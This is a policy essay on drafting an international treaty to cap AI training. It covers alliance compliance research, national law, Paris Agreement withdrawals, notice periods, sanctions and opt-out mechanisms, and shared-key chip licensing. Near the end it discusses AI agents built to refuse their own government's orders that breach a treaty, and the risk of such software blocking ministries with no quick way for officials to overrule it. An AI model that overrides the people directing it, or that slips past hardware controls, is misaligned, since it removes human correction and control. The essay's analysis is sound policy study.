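Governments also anticipate future tests of a treaty when they choose its terms. Chiba and colleagues argued in 2015 that democratic leaders promise less because they have more to fear from breaking a promise, since voters can remove them fairly easily. They tested this on the 536 alliances, allowing for factors such as the threats the members faced and how similar their interests were. The predicted probability that an alliance required only consultation was 20% if none of its founding members was a democracy, 35% if half were, and 55% if all were. Democracies that did promise to defend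 each other were more likely to limit the promise to particular enemies, places or circumstances. Fjelstul and Reiter (2019), in *Explaining incompleteness and conditionality in alliance agreements*, found that democracies specifically favour conditions that make it less clear what counts as compliance, which gives a leader more room to argue that staying out broke no promise.

This helps to explain a long dispute over whether democracies are better allies. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that democracies were less likely to break their promises. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, concluded the opposite and suggested that changes of government and organised interest groups make democratic promises less dependable. But their main analysis counted any war that an ally fought, whether or not the treaty covered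 it, which makes countries that write narrow promises look unreliable. Nieman and Gibler, in a guest post for *Political Violence at a Glance*, offer another explanation, that democracies tend to be in peaceful regions where nobody tests their promises.

The bias can also make firm wording look less effective than it is. Leppo, in *Crafting Commitment*, finds that a partner's reliability influences how precise states try to make a treaty. If governments insist on firm wording with partners they distrust, firm treaties will fail more often for reasons unrelated to the wording.

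### Tests of the wording itself

Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of constitutional-process clauses. Benson comes closest, having sorted 319 alliance commitments by wording and compared how often other states started military disputes with the members. His "probabilistic" category covers 64 commitments that let an ally stay out or limit its help even after an attack. His leading example is the constitutional-process clause in the American treaty with Taiwan.

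Promises to defend a member if it was attacked were associated with an 18% lower probability of a dispute. For a minor power with a major-power ally, the probability of a violent dispute was 39% lower. Probabilistic promises had no statistically significant effect on disputes overall.

The comparison is too imprecise to settle the question in Schelling's favour. Within Benson's margin of error, the probabilistic promises could have reduced disputes by about 21% or increased them by about 18%, so their effect could still be as large as that of the firm promises. The category also includes treaties that excuse an ally if the victim provoked the attack, a condition that has little to do with legislatures. One example is the 1882 Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy. Almost all of the United States' bilateral defence treaties contain the constitutional-process formula, so any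 effect of the clause is hard to separate from the effect of having a superpower as an ally.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers randomly assign which terms each person reads. *Manipulating Public Beliefs about Alliance Compliance* (Reiter and Greenhill, 2024) reports two survey experiments on American adults. According to their Defense One article, *NATO's Article 5 isn't as ironclad as many think* (2024), nearly 5,000 people read about a powerful neighbour attacking an American ally. Some were also told that the treaty, which resembled NATO's, did not require the United States to send troops. Both groups leaned towards defending the ally, but support was significantly lower among those told this. The legal argument persuaded people more than an appeal to the national interest, and leaders were freest to stay out when the President and the opposition agreed.

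This is the best evidence that flexible wording reduces the penalty for staying out, as Fearon's theory would predict. But it comes from Americans' answers to a survey, and a foreign government might judge American intentions by troop deployments and past behaviour instead.

Other experiments suggest that a promise still matters considerably to voters. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, in *Military Alliances and Public Support for War* (2021), found that Americans were much more willing to defend a country if a treaty committed the United States to do so. People worried about their country's reputation and felt a moral duty to the ally. In a similar experiment on 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries, Tomz, Weeks and Bansak (2023), in *How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support for war*, found that voters were far more willing to defend a country if it belonged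 to the alliance than if it did not. A promise can therefore have political force even when the treaty leaves the decision to each state, as NATO's does. Neither study compared NATO's terms with a commitment to act automatically, which might have had a stronger effect.

### From invasions to training runs

Violations of a ban on AI training may be easier to hide than the invasions that alliances are meant to deter. If inspectors detected only half of all violations in the invented example, the average penalty under the looser treaty would fall from 60 to 30, too little to deter cheating. For the penalty to be large enough, they would have to detect more than two-thirds. Better inspections could therefore add more to the treaty's credibility than firmer wording would.

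The example adds up the members' penalties, which suits fines or separate trade restrictions, but other responses may combine differently. Making the most advanced AI chips depends on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, so one of those suppliers might be able to cut off new production alone. If each has a 60% chance of acting, independently of the others, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. But if the violator can buy existing chips or rent computing power from any of three countries, all three must refuse. The chance that all three do so is only 22%, compared with 73% if each has a 90% chance of refusing. Firm promises therefore matter most where one country that keeps selling can make the others' refusals ineffective.

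States might be more willing to respond than they are in alliances, since they would lose money in an embargo rather than lives in a war. About fifty governments imposed sanctions on Italy in 1935, but none was ready to fight it over Ethiopia. However, Amadori and co-authors concede that a superpower close to artificial superintelligence might endure any embargo. If it valued superintelligence at 1,000 rather than 40, ten countries that were certain to respond could still impose a loss of only 100, and no treaty wording would deter it.

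Alliance research examines whether countries help others after an attack, so it is least useful for judging whether they will meet the central duty in a training ban, which is to restrain their own companies. Voters who would be ashamed to abandon an ally under attack may feel no shame when a local company quietly finishes training a model, and may even be proud of it.

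## Do states comply more when obligations run through their own law?

Writing a cap on AI training into national law could make a government more likely to comply. It gives people inside the country ways to enforce the cap, since a regulator has staff to apply it, campaigners can sue, and voters can punish a clear breach. It also makes the promise slower to reverse, because a new leader can drop a policy in a day but needs the legislature to repeal a statute.

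Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to plan how they will meet binding limits on emissions. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's plan did not meet the Act's requirements, and in May 2024 it ruled against the replacement too. No foreign government could have obtained either judgment. The judges could make ministers write a better plan but could not cut emissions themselves.

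National law can also lower compliance. A legislature can pass a law that is weaker than the treaty requires, pass it late, or refuse to pass one. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention was late and weaker than the convention requires. A regulator may then apply the national law faithfully while the country remains in breach of the treaty.

A Canadian statute meant to enforce a treaty failed. In 2007 opposition parties passed an act requiring the government to plan how it would meet its target under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The government, which had opposed the act, produced a plan that openly missed the target. Friends of the Earth sued, but the Federal Court held that the dispute was for parliament to resolve, not judges. In December 2011 the government, whose party now had a majority in parliament, gave notice that it was leaving the protocol.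 Parliament repealed the act six months later.

### What 224 studies found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of research on whether treaties achieve their aims. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail for a combined statistical analysis, Hoffman explained in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise studies in which only trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. The treaty with the most harmful results was the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associated with an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign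 human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

Poirier and Hoffman's review found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature under drafters' control that seemed to improve treaties' results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not seem to help. Enforcement here means measures such as financial sanctions on a country or its expulsion from a treaty body. The review therefore supports penalties between states, but it did not test whether national courts and regulators make treaties work better.

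Its findings on timing are more relevant to national law. Studies that measured effects from signature found the largest ones. Effects from ratification were much smaller, and there were none from entry into force, according to Hoffman. If implementing laws caused most of the effect, one would expect larger effects at the later stages, since many countries pass these laws around ratification or later. Hoffman explains the pattern by arguing that negotiating and signing a treaty changes what governments regard as normal behaviour.

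This counts against the national-law theory, but not strongly. Britain usually passes its law before it ratifies, so some of the law's effect would appear before ratification. Governments may also sign treaties when they are already planning to change. Trade treaties, the one group that clearly works, take effect largely through national customs law, and importers notice at once if an official charges the wrong tariff.

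### Unable or unwilling?

States can comply with a treaty that fails to achieve its purpose. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the whaling convention, whose parties fully respected their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed. An AI treaty with too generous a training threshold could fail in the same way.

Chayes and Chayes argue that nobody can measure how often states comply with treaties in general. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to combine these into one measure. They assume that states usually try to comply, partly because officials follow a treaty's rules by habit instead of constantly reconsidering whether to comply. An official who proposes breaking a rule has to persuade everyone else. Putting a treaty into national law should strengthen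 this habit.

On this view, most breaches are not deliberate. They happen because the treaty is ambiguous, because the state lacks the capacity to carry it out, or because social and economic change takes time. Capacity matters most when a treaty regulates private behaviour. Any government can comply with a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere by not conducting one. But to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30%, it needs a law, detailed regulations, technical experts and money to enforce the rules on power stations and drivers. A training cap is mostly like the emissions cut. The United States and China could afford the inspectors, but a small country that hosts foreign data centres might struggle to.

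Chayes and Chayes also describe a case in which a state interpreted an ambiguous duty for itself. In the 1980s the Reagan administration was developing a space-based missile defence, and Congress insisted that the tests stay within the traditional reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Pentagon set up a legal unit to check each test against intricate internal rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. A national AI regulator could likewise satisfy itself that a training run was legal without convincing anybody abroad.

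Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that a good compliance record may only show that states make easy promises. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, whose music is easier to play. Research on alliances has the same selection problem.

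To compare treaties fairly, Downs and colleagues propose looking at depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need harsher penalties. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each side would answer cheating with two rounds of high tariffs. Even if the punishment lasted forever, the deepest cut it could sustain would be about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper treaties would still need harsher penalties if the numbers were different.

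Each explanation can be true of different treaties. A limit that actually constrained AI training would be very deep, because companies would give up models they badly want to build and governments might give up a military advantage. Downs and colleagues' explanation therefore fits the United States and China better. Technical help and clearer drafting will do little to restrain a government that understands the cap and wants to exceed it.

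### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 leaves even more to each country than a constitutional-process clause does, because each country chooses what to promise. Parties are legally bound to submit a new emissions pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years, to report on their progress, and to pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting the pledge. They are not bound to reach the target, since the pledge need only be one that the party "intends to achieve". A committee reviews compliance but cannot penalize parties.

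On the last day of the Paris climate negotiations, American officials noticed that the draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. The organisers changed the word to "should". A binding duty to cut emissions would probably have required the Senate's consent, and President Obama had little chance of getting it. He joined by executive agreement instead.

| Date | American step | Who took it |
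|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | Joined the UN climate convention, the parent treaty | President George H. W. Bush, with the Senate's consent |
| September 2016 | Joined the Paris Agreement | President Obama |
| November 2020 | Left Paris | President Trump |
| February 2021 | Rejoined Paris | President Biden |
| January 2026 | Left Paris again | President Trump |
| February 2027 | Due to leave the parent treaty | President Trump |

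The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement on 19 February 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The UN received notice of the second withdrawal on 27 January 2025, a week after Trump's inauguration, and the withdrawal took effect a year later (United Nations' *United States of America* (2025)). On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the agreement's parent convention, the UNFCCC, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The withdrawal from the UNFCCC takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations' *United States of America* (2026)).

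Many states have been late even in submitting their pledges. New pledges were due in February 2025, but Finke notes that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by that September. By 9 November 2026 the number was 163, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from COP31, the annual climate conference.

Countries have done less than they pledged. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected warming this century of 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully carried out their pledges, and 2.8°C under existing policies. Countries were not on track for their 2030 pledges, let alone the new ones for 2035 (Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*). In October 2026 the UN raised the projection for full pledges to 2.6°C. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan,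 2026) reports that about half of the increase came from removing the American pledge.

The COP31 draft is more favourable. It credits the agreement with lowering expected warming from more than 4°C, "according to some projections", to about 2.6°C. Some of that drop would have happened anyway as solar panels and batteries became cheaper, but nobody knows how much. The 2.6°C figure also assumes that governments will meet pledges they are currently missing. Still, the gap between pledges and policies suggests that many pledges went beyond what countries already planned to do. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the pledges had some depth, but the agreement set no penalty for breaking them.

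American national law slowed Trump's reversal, but only by months. He could leave the Paris Agreement with a signature, but cutting back tax credits for wind and solar power took an act of Congress, which passed the Senate in July 2025 only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. The administration needed until February 2026 to repeal the official finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, the legal basis for regulating them. Harlan reports that recent American policy changes will add 0.9 billion tonnes of emissions by 2030, about as much as Japan emits in a year, though American emissions should still fall. The Paris Agreement did not forbid any of these changes, so Trump could have made them without leaving it.

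### Leaving without the legislature

The US Constitution sets out how the country makes treaties but not how it ends them. In December 1978 President Carter gave a year's notice that he was ending the Senate-approved defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed *Goldwater v. Carter* in December 1979 without deciding who was right, and the treaty ended on 1 January 1980.

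Later presidents have acted as though Carter won. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002, although the Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2. Trump left a treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles in 2019 that the Senate had approved by 93 to 5. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018) argues that the Constitution gives the President no general power to leave agreements unilaterally. It proposes a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement would require as much participation by Congress as joining it. Presidents have left agreements without that participation for decades, and no court has stopped them.

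Congress has tried to limit the President's power to leave treaties by statute. A 2019 law required the administration to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later called the requirement unconstitutional. A stricter law, from December 2023, forbids the President to leave the North Atlantic Treaty without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and bars spending on an unauthorised exit. Courts have not ruled on this law, and it cannot make a President send troops to defend an ally.

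If the President withdrew from an AI treaty, the American law implementing it would still hold companies to the training cap until Congress repealed it, unless Congress had written the law to lapse with the treaty. Many members of Congress would want that condition, because without it American companies could still be capped after their Chinese rivals were free. But the condition would also let the President end the law by withdrawing from the treaty.

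Other countries' courts have been more willing to intervene. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer 2019) discusses Britain's exit from the European Union, which needed an Act of Parliament because the UK Supreme Court held in 2017 that ministers could not remove a source of domestic law by themselves. That reasoning probably would not protect an ordinary AI treaty, whose implementing Act would stay in force after ministers withdrew from the treaty. South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, but withdrew the notice after a South African court ruled the following February that parliament had to approve first.

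South Africa could revoke its notice of withdrawal only because the withdrawal had not yet taken effect, as Article 68 of the Vienna Convention requires. The court ruled four months and three days after the notice, so if the notice period had been four months, South Africa would already have left the treaty.

Leaving can also be easier than returning. Only parties to the parent climate convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so after February 2027 a future President would have to rejoin the convention first. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's consent from 1992 would still be enough. If it is not, reversing what Trump did with a signature would take a two-thirds vote in the Senate. American politicians at COP31 promised that the country would return to the agreement "with humility" (Volcovici 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*), but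 they could not make that decision.

### Four months or twelve

A treaty with no withdrawal clause is hard to leave lawfully. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party may withdraw from one only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Most drafters prefer to include a withdrawal clause, which some scholars think also attracts members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that the right to leave insures parties against changed circumstances, while a long notice period protects each party against sudden exits by the others.

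| Treaty or proposal | Notice | Must the state give a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | No |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | Yes, "extraordinary events" |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Six months | Yes, "extraordinary events" |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after three years' membership | No |
| If Anyone Builds It (2025) | Twelve months | Yes, "extraordinary events" |
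| Finke (2026) | Four months | Yes, "extraordinary events" |

A requirement to cite extraordinary events before withdrawing limits a government less than it seems to, because the government itself decides whether those events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The requirement can still cause disputes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. In 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed to be out the next day. Many parties to the treaty have never accepted that claim.

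Finke bases the four-month notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a data centre. If a country that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre for them, the parties should be free to train larger models before it catches up. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is twelve months, but one company has completed a frontier data centre in about four, so Finke uses the shorter time. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied 86 agreements. Four months falls at the 28th percentile of their notice periods, so roughly seven in ten were longer.

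The calculation assumes that parties cannot prevent or predict the outsider's growth in computing power, but that they notice the construction when it begins. If satellites reveal it two months late, a party that gives notice that day stays under the cap for two months after the site is ready. Faster construction would shorten the warning time further. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

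Four months is the longest that a worried party can safely wait. But if the departing country is the one that wants to race, the remaining parties benefit from a longer wait, because they need time to persuade it to stay, prepare sanctions or decide to leave themselves. Finke's derivation does not cover how long that takes.

The earlier version of MIRI's draft, *If Anyone Builds It*, recognises a sovereign right to withdraw but removes almost every reason to use it. It gives withdrawing states twelve months and demands much more of them. During that year, a departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI, and must hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, it is still subject to Protective Actions if credible evidence indicates that it is working towards ASI.

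A requirement to surrender chips before leaving the treaty would work best on a state that wanted to leave for reasons unrelated to building ASI. A government leaving to build ASI would want to keep its chips. If it refused to surrender them, it would breach the treaty while still a party, and the other parties would again have to decide on sanctions or force. They would also know its intentions up to a year earlier than if it had cheated in secret, so a government planning to race might never give notice.

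## Can national procedures act fast enough for AI?

The European Union took 20.3 months to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention after signing it, from September 2024 to May 2026. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a one-hour time horizon at signature would double about 5.6 times by ratification, reaching about 50 hours.

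### What the fiftyfold figure means

The calculation applies the latest pace to the whole period. According to Kinniment and colleagues, horizons rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, also 20 months, though METR had added harder tasks by then. The trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous statistical analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis treated uncertainty about human working times. A 10% error in the doubling time, in either direction, would change the factor of 50 to between 35 and 77. The horizons of individual models are much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

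The practical meaning of a fiftyfold increase is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with answers that a computer can check. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work. Models do worse when the work needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on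 how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in the OpenAI data and 41 times as long as those in the Google data.

The EU was also in no hurry, and was joining a treaty rather than responding to an emergency. Suppose a parliament takes five weeks to vote on an embargo. At the pace METR reports, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by only about a quarter in that time. The danger is that the forbidden training run finishes before the vote, and that danger would be just as great if AI progress elsewhere had stopped.

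The comparison therefore matters most for a treaty's numerical limits. Developers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same computation, so a training threshold that needs new ratifications for every change will soon permit models that its drafters meant to prevent. Responses to violations need to come within days or weeks. Existing treaties and national laws allow fast updates or fast responses in several ways without abolishing national consent.

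### Sanctions that Congress wrote in advance

In 1994 Congress decided how the United States would respond if a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers tested a nuclear bomb. Under the U.S. Code's *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*, once the President determines that such a test has happened, he "shall forthwith impose" seven kinds of sanctions, from ending arms sales to banning American bank loans to that country's government. He can delay them once, for up to 30 days on which Congress is in session, but needs a new law to waive any of them.

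India announced three tests on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. President Clinton signed the determination on 13 May, without using the delay. Grimmett (2001) explains in *Nuclear Sanctions* that nobody had used the law before and it had no implementing regulations, so the administration needed until 18 June to announce its full plan. Still, Congress did not have to vote on anything in May, because it had reserved the decision to itself and made it four years earlier.

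The law deterred neither country. India knew the penalty and tested anyway. The US government had no chance to remind it beforehand, because the tests "completely surprised" US intelligence and policymakers, according to *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* (1998). Pakistan saw the United States impose sanctions on India and tested fifteen days later, on 28 May. Both governments evidently valued the bomb more than what they would lose under sanctions.

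Congress had also forgotten to include a procedure for ending the sanctions, so each relaxation required new legislation. In July 1998 Congress exempted farm credits, which mattered to American exporters. That October it let the President waive some of the sanctions for a year, and in October 1999 it removed the time limit. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush wanted Pakistan's help and waived the remaining sanctions. Under the U.S. Code, the 1999 waiver ends automatically for either country if that country tests again.

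A legislature could copy the 1994 law for an AI embargo, replacing munitions with chips. The weak point would be the finding that starts the embargo, which the 1994 law leaves to a President who could delay making it if the facts were inconvenient. An AI law could instead tie the embargo to the treaty inspectors' report.

### When silence counts as consent

Under an opt-out rule, a change binds every party that does not object by a deadline. International shipping adopted this rule after several sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea never took effect. Each amendment needed express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and governments did not get round to accepting them. Under the 1974 convention that replaced it, an amendment to the technical rules enters into force on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together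 have at least half the world's merchant tonnage. An amendment that enters into force does not bind the states that objected to it.

The method works, but not very quickly. After the September 2001 attacks, governments wrote a security code for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and had in force by July 2004. Getting from adoption to entry into force took nearly 19 months, almost as long as the EU took with the AI convention.

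Treaty drafters can shorten the deadline for states to act, as World Health Organization members did in 2022 when they cut the time for rejecting an amendment to its rules on disease outbreaks from 18 months to 10. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that change and kept the longer period. The United States rejected the next set of amendments in July 2025, a day before the deadline, and they took effect for most other members in September.

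An opt-out rule would work poorly for lowering a training threshold. The state most likely to object is the one planning a large run, and if the United States exempted itself from a lower threshold, China would be unlikely to stay under it. The rule suits changes that no state has much reason to refuse, such as the format of inspection reports or additions to a list of controlled chips. It also shifts power from parliaments to governments, because a government that likes an amendment can let the deadline for objecting pass even if its parliament opposes the change.

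### Changing the numbers by vote

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, parties can vote to tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority, including majorities of both developing and developed countries. This "adjustment" binds all parties about six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it.

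In September 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out one group of refrigerants ten years earlier than planned, and the adjustment was in force the following May. In October 2016 they added a different group by amendment, which the United States ratified six years later. The parties have made every adjustment so far by consensus, so nobody knows how a country would behave after losing a vote. But the possibility of a vote probably makes consensus easier to reach.

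The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its schedule for phasing out ozone-depleting substances whenever an adjustment makes the Montreal Protocol's schedule stricter. Congress therefore had to consent only once to this type of change, and each new schedule bound American companies after the agency issued its rules.

For a training threshold, the best model is for legislatures to approve a range when they approve the treaty, and for member states to adjust the cap within it. For example, a treaty could set the cap at 10^25 FLOP and let a special majority move it anywhere between 10^24 and 10^25. A cap outside that range would go back to the legislatures. The majority would have to include both the United States and China, since neither would let other states lower its limit.

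MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, lets one official act alone on emergency cuts for 30 days. No treaty seems to have tested this exact rule, but Britain has used a similar one at home. On 26 March 2020, ministers imposed England's first Covid lockdown through regulations that would lapse after 28 days without Parliament's approval. Days of recess did not count toward the 28, and the House of Commons approved the regulations on 4 May, more than five weeks after they took effect.

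Lowering the cap for thirty days would do little lasting harm, because a company can resume a paused training run from its last saved copy. The larger risk is that the official could issue the same change again on the day it lapses, which MIRI's text does not forbid. Repeated renewals would amount to a permanent rule that nobody had approved.

### Starting before ratification

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows states to apply a treaty provisionally while ratification is pending. In 1994, Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors. The treaty required signatories to apply it provisionally, but only as far as this was consistent with their "constitution, laws or regulations". Russia never ratified it and announced in 2009 that it would not.

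By then the Russian state had broken up the oil company Yukos, whose main shareholders had brought claims under the treaty. Russia argued that its law did not let the government accept arbitration of such disputes without parliament's approval. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague rejected the argument and awarded the shareholders more than $50 billion. A Dutch court annulled the award in 2016, a higher court restored it in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal in October 2025. Provisional application can therefore bind a state, but a short reference to national law can lead to two decades of litigation.

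A government can provisionally apply only the parts of a treaty that it already has the power to carry out. The United States could therefore start a chip embargo on the day it signed an AI treaty, but it could not cap domestic training. Legislators may also resent a treaty taking effect before they have voted, which could make them less inclined to approve it.

### When a veto brings sanctions back

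When the UN Security Council endorsed a deal in July 2015 that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for an end to UN sanctions, it ensured that no veto could stop the sanctions from returning. If any participant in the deal complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran as they could have protected it from new sanctions.

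Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions off received only four of the nine votes it needed, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay failed a week later. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, and the EU restored its own measures within two days. Russia and China declared the procedure void and refused to recognise the result.

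The United States had tried to use the same procedure in August 2020, two years after President Trump left the deal. Nearly all the other Council members replied that the United States was no longer a participant and had no right to complain, and the sanctions did not return. A snapback removes the argument over whether to punish, but states can still argue over who may trigger it.

Restoring controls automatically after a complaint could repair a weakness in MIRI's draft, which seems to let the United States and China each block a finding against itself. Suppose the treaty relaxed chip controls for members that accept inspections, and a complaint restored the controls after 30 days unless the council voted otherwise. An accused great power could then no longer use its veto to stop the controls from returning. But its rival could bring them back on weak evidence, then use its own veto to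 keep them in place.

| Design | What each state still decides | For a training threshold | For an embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions law passed in advance | Whether to pass or repeal the law | Useful for adopting later cuts at home | Good |
| Opt-out rule | Whether to object in time | Poor | Good for updating lists of chips |
| Adjustment by majority | Its vote, and the range it approves at ratification | Good | Good for updating lists of chips |
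| Temporary change | Whether to extend it, if the state has a vote | Good for urgent cuts | Good for new types of chip |
| Provisional application | Whether to sign on these terms, and when to stop | Only where regulators already have the power | Good |
| Snapback | Whether to complain, and how to carry out the result | Poor | Good against states that had won relief |

None of these designs suits military force, because a government can't undo a mistaken air strike the way it can lift an embargo or let a training run resume.

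### Chips that need several keys

Engineers could build part of a treaty into the hardware. Finke mentions proposals under which the parties collectively hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that a single state can halt AI development by withholding its key. For example, each chip could require a new digital licence every few weeks, valid only if enough governments have signed it. The chips would then stop by default unless enough governments agreed to keep them running.

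The American Thor missiles stationed in Britain from 1959 to 1963 are a rough precedent. A British and an American officer each had to turn a key before a launch, so either country could prevent one. The main sovereignty objection to a similar arrangement for AI chips is that either country could shut down the other's economy by refusing, which was not possible with the missiles. Hospitals, banks and armies may by now rely on the data centres that house the chips.

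The risk of a wrongful shutdown depends heavily on how many signatures a licence needs. Suppose five governments hold signing keys, and each has a 2% chance in any month of withholding its signature by mistake. If all five must sign, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 1 − 0.98^5, or almost 10% a month. If any three are enough, it falls below 0.01%, but a key-holding state that breaks the limit then needs only two other governments to sign with it to keep its chips running.

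Security is just as difficult. A thief who copied enough signing keys could license forbidden runs, and a hacker who blocked the licences could disable a country's computers remotely. The government that the chips are meant to restrain would also hold them, and its engineers would have years to look for a way around the lock. MIRI wants tamper-resistant mechanisms that can distinguish training from the ordinary use of a finished model, but these are not ready, so its draft agreement would begin with inspectors who have physical access to the chips. Finke hopes for shared keys but recommends treaty terms on the assumption that states do not have them.

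Each country's own procedures would still govern how it uses its keys. One country could let a minister withhold a signature, while another could require a vote in parliament. Because the chips stop when a country doesn't sign, a parliament that failed to act could stop them by accident.

### Agents built to obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building treaty commitments into software. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, would follow its government's instructions unless they would breach a designated treaty. For instance, an agent running a customs ministry's licensing system would refuse to approve a shipment of chips to a country under embargo, even if the minister ordered it to. The article calls this a "self-executing" commitment, meaning that the agent's design carries out the treaty, not that courts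 can apply it.

The article mainly argues that a state might not need to see the daily tasks of a rival's AI agents if it could verify that they were built to refuse unlawful tasks. Without that assurance, checking that the rival is using its agents lawfully would normally require seeing what they do, which may include military planning and intelligence work. The designers would also have to decide how the agents interpret a treaty. The article considers having them apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules of interpretation, or writing special rules and setting up a body to rule on disputes. It argues that the state that deploys an agent should be responsible for what the agent does.

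The proposal has a large gap as a limit on AI training because it covers only agents that states deploy, while private companies train the largest models. It also depends on the treaty's wording. An agent could apply "no exports of AI chips to the state concerned" fairly mechanically, but it would find almost nothing to refuse under "such action as it deems necessary, in accordance with its constitutional processes". Deciding whether a government has acted in good faith takes judgement, and METR found models weakest at that kind of work.

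A government could also keep a second set of agents without the restriction, or give the forbidden task to people. And if every ministry uses the same model, a single misreading of the treaty would block all of them at once, whereas a confused customs officer delays only one shipment. No parliament would have voted for that, and officials might have no lawful way to overrule the software quickly.

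### A combined clause

Shared keys and obedient agents are not ready to carry a treaty, but drafters can already combine the legal designs. An invented clause for a treaty that caps training at 10^25 FLOP might read as follows:

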